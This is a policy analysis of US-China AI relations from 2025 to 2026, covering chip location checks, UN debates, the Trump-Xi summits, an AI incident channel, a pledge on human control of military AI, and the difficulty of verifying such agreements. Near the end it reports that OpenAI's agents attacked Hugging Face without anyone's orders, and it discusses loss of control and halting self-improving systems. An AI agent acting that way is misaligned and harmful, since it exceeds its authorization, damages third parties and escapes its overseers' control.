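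The plan did call for verifying where American chips went. According to PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*, it proposed location-checking features on advanced chips and closer monitoring to keep the technology away from adversaries. Meanwhile, the administration wanted to sell more. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, Trump rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, a set of worldwide rules on access to compute, and began to promote American AI abroad. The plan offered allies a full package of chips, models and software, on the grounds that they would otherwise buy from America's rivals.

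These two policies increased the need for checks. The U.S. Department of Commerce later allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 older chips, so the U.S. government would have trouble finding even a seventh of one order if it were diverted.

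A treaty against loss of control could use the same location checks, but under the Action Plan the United States would monitor chips in other countries without any other country monitoring chips in the United States. This is verification against a rival, by the test of whether a government also wants checks on its own laboratories.

### At the United Nations

The UN Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that he also called existential risk an "ideological fixation".

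Earlier in the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio had given the Council nearly the opposite advice. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he described both fears that could lead states to demand verification. He said advanced AI might give a few countries or companies a strategic advantage, and that it might permanently escape human control. He asked governments to plan for such outcomes even if they were unlikely. He said their agreements would have to be verifiable because countries may not trust each other, and he mentioned research on software and hardware for verification.

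Kratsios had not changed his position by the following February, when he said in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). However, he was objecting to international bodies and central control, and two countries can inspect each other without either, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. His statement therefore did not rule out a bargain with China alone.

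### The administration's reasons

The administration's first reason was Vance's fear that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Supporters thought earlier policy had focused on the risks of AI and neglected what people would lose without it. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of precautionary rules. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the move away from treating AI mainly as a safety problem. The loss is real and easy to overlook, because nobody can point to the medicine or company that a rule prevented. But it is a weaker argument against inspecting a handful of the largest developers than against regulating every business that uses AI.

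The second reason was competition with China. If American rules slowed American companies while Chinese companies carried on, China would take the lead and the world would be no safer. A government can reason this way without wanting domination, because in the trust dilemma too, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing.

Finally, the administration doubted the claims about catastrophe. This doubt was easier to defend in 2025 than later. Even the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the systems of the time as too weak to pose loss-of-control risks. But the warnings were mostly about future systems, and calling the fear a fixation, as Kratsios did, does not show that it is wrong.

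These reasons reinforce each other. In Aarne and Petrie's model, governments race if they hold roughly the views that the Trump administration expressed in public. The administration's policy was consistent with its beliefs, so anyone who wanted a different policy had to change those beliefs, or at least its estimate of what China would do.

### What the critics feared

Axios (2025) concluded from Kratsios's speech that the United States might be outside any global agreement on how to handle an AI disaster. An agreement without one of the two leading AI powers couldn't limit much. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* was harsher, though it conceded that effective global governance of AI was hardly close even before the speech.

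By declaring that it seeks unchallenged dominance, the United States also feeds the fear that Patell and Guest think could start a preventive war. A Chinese official who reads the opening of the Action Plan learns that the United States intends to be in a position to do what it likes, and will then find even sincere American safety proposals harder to believe.

The critics were right that the United States had stopped treating loss of control as a subject for diplomacy. Any claim that it had also stopped looking for dangerous capabilities was weaker, since CAISI continued testing. But the tests were not linked to other countries' tests or to any limit that a result could trigger.

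### From the Beijing summit to the Washington summit

Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) identified their shared worry as misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. This is the easiest threat for rivals to agree on, and the scientists at the London dialogue had chosen to focus on it a month earlier.

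In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would take place before Xi came to Washington on 24 September. They would be the two countries' first talks on AI under Trump. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the race, rather than out of concern about AI, and they expected tighter controls on Chinese AI to follow. Trump soon made a similar accusation against China.

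The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's summary of the September summit's two results on AI. The governments would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" by November to exchange views on risks and benefits, and they would have a channel for "SI incidents". Despite its name, the dialogue is not specifically about AI that far exceeds human ability. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

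Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other, and both points were still unclear in November.

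Xi repeated during the visit that AI should remain "under human control", according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. Trump's remarks to reporters on 26 September were about the race with China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him ruling out any "brakes" and saying of the Chinese, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". He put the lead at a year or more, perhaps two, and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

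Trump seems to have been talking about sharing technology rather than inspectors, but inspectors would need some of the access he was refusing. He behaved like Daley's confident leader, whereas the frontrunner in Roussel and colleagues' model gladly pauses if its rival does. Trump may think the risk of catastrophe is much smaller than the model assumes, that China would not really pause, or that a pause would never end.

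His suspicion of China has some basis, since a country that is behind gains if the leader stops. But two weeks earlier the Foreign Ministry did not welcome even the slowdown Dario Amodei proposed, which fits poorly with that suspicion.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American statement of a shared danger on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that the two countries expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The dialogue was also meant to keep the technology subject to human judgement and to guard against shared risks. In Paris 21 months earlier, Vance had presented that kind of caution as an obstacle. Bessent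 also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips for China. The new rules covered data centres in other countries, where Chinese companies could rent American chips that they weren't allowed to buy. A ban on renting is harder to check than a ban on selling, because the chip never moves through customs. Enforcing it means knowing who the data centre's customers are, and whether the customer on the contract is the one using the chips. Rivalry was thus pushing the United States from counting chips towards watching their use, which is more intrusive. Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November.

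Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The dispute over chips barely affected the meeting. In its published account, China called for cooperation to manage AI risks and keep the technology under human control, and did not mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

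Bessent announced the main AI result on television the next day. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, also from Reuters, he said that people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He thought this had "nothing to do with competition".

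The two halves of his description don't quite match. The first covers any military decision and the second only major actions, so a small drone that picks its own target might break the first promise but not the second. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that an officer switched the system on that morning. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is even more general. In it, Xi asks for cooperation to keep AI under human control.

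Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Compliance would be very hard to check. An inspector could confirm that a weapon had a button for a human operator, but the owner could change the software after the inspector left, and in a war no inspector would be there to see whether a person pressed the button.

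*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump, speaking about his meeting with Xi, mentioned "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He also said that "whoever wins SI wins". When NBC asked what the minimum safeguards would be, he replied that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* (Realitatea).

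American policy had been moving towards more autonomous warfare. In September the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Two bills by Senator Mark Kelly, meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in war, had not passed. A law of that kind would have been better evidence of American intentions than the pledge, because a president can't repeal a law on his own.

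The two presidents are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the American hosts had cut back the agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for that meeting.

### Which reason each item serves

None of the AI measures announced between May and November 2026 provides for inspection. For comparison, the table also includes the chip restrictions, which Washington imposed on its own.

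| Measure | Reason it mainly serves | What the other side must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Shared dangers, chiefly misuse so far | That officials say what they really think |
| Incident channel | Loss of control, misuse and accidental war | That a government notices its incidents and reports them |
| Exchange of testing practice | Loss of control and misuse | Very little, since each side can try a method for itself |
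| Human involvement in military decisions | Accidental war, and loss of control over weapons already in use | Everything |
| "Joint guardrails" | Unclear | Nothing yet, because nobody has defined them |
| American chip restrictions | Rivalry | Not applicable; the United States does its own checking |

The military pledge does not restrict the development of AI, though it looks like an agreement about control. A state could put an officer in charge of every weapon and still build a system that its developers couldn't shut down. The pledge resembles Stein's common aversions, because no government wants a machine to start a war for it. In battle, though, the side that waits for a human decision may be slower, so each side also has some reason to cheat.

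The incident channel most directly addresses the shared fear of uncontrollable AI, but its value depends on whether governments use it. Suppose American officials think a leading Chinese laboratory has a 20 per cent chance of a serious incident in a given year, and that Beijing would report one only 30 per cent of the time. A year without a report should lower their estimate that an incident occurred from 20 to about 15 per cent, which offers little reassurance. If they expected Beijing to report an incident 90 per cent of the time, a year without a report would lower the estimate to about 2 per cent.

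Another limit, suggested by the Hugging Face incident, is that a government relying on its companies for warnings can't pass them on until the companies notice the problem. Even with a channel, Washington could not have warned Beijing about OpenAI's agents before OpenAI had traced the attack to them.

These summits produced little verification of anything, so the lack of inspections is weak evidence about AI in particular. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also signed a declaration with President Putin. The three leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war but set no measures or dates for reducing their arsenals, although governments have known how to inspect missiles for decades.

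The week of the Shenzhen meeting offers some evidence on whether safety can be kept apart from rivalry. Washington tightened its chip controls and Beijing threatened to retaliate, yet three days after the new rules the two leaders still agreed on something about AI. This was possible partly because the agreement didn't require either side to reveal secrets or give up capabilities. An agreement that involved inspectors would have been a much harder test. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the measure of success would be whether the leaders' promises turned into working arrangements.

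### Americans who kept the safety argument

In July 2026, more than 1,300 developers and corporate leaders warned in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" that automated AI research could outrun human control. They thought they could be close to automating AI research, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing it. Clarke calls the request vague, and it does not specify what the tools are, who would use them or when.

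Still, the signatories based their argument on loss of control, and they made it to the government that had dismissed that concern. The danger they describe doesn't depend on which country automates AI research first. The administration could also grant their request without slowing American companies, by funding research on verification now so that it has the option of a verified limit later. Bessent's exchange of testing practice is a small step towards such a limit, though it wouldn't let either country confirm that the other was keeping to an agreed pace.

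The signatories know the technology better than most officials do, and many would have reason to keep quiet if they thought only of their employers' next product. But the statement did not commit anyone to stop, and leading companies might favor a pace that kept newcomers behind them.

Two weeks earlier, a conference of Nobel laureates and other experts near Rome had asked for more. Its participants, who included AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wanted measures to prevent fully automated self-improvement of AI without "the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". They also called for a treaty to keep meaningful human control over nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen pledge resembles the proposed treaty, but it was a spoken promise.

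### Incidents or diplomacy

The safety language may have returned because the incidents of 2026 frightened American officials, or because two presidents who wanted good relations needed something to agree on. The timing suggests that it began with diplomacy. Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in May, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Each later step was also tied to a summit. The channel was tied to the September summit and the military pledge to the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent gave his speech the week before Shenzhen.

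In Shenzhen, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said of farm trade that both sides might prefer to start with something relatively easy, to show results and build trust. His point applies equally to an AI dialogue.

The incidents may have influenced what the governments chose to discuss. The May dialogue had apparently focused more on criminals, but a channel for reporting AI incidents is an obvious idea after a summer in which agents attacked a company without anyone's orders. The models were also getting stronger throughout the year, which would have worried officials even if nothing had gone wrong. These explanations are hard to separate because either would have led to more talk about safety in the autumn.

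Four months before Bessent's interview after Shenzhen, an American company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. An American official alarmed by the break-in would presumably worry about American laboratories losing control of their AI. But in the interview, Bessent claimed that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". He thought the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.
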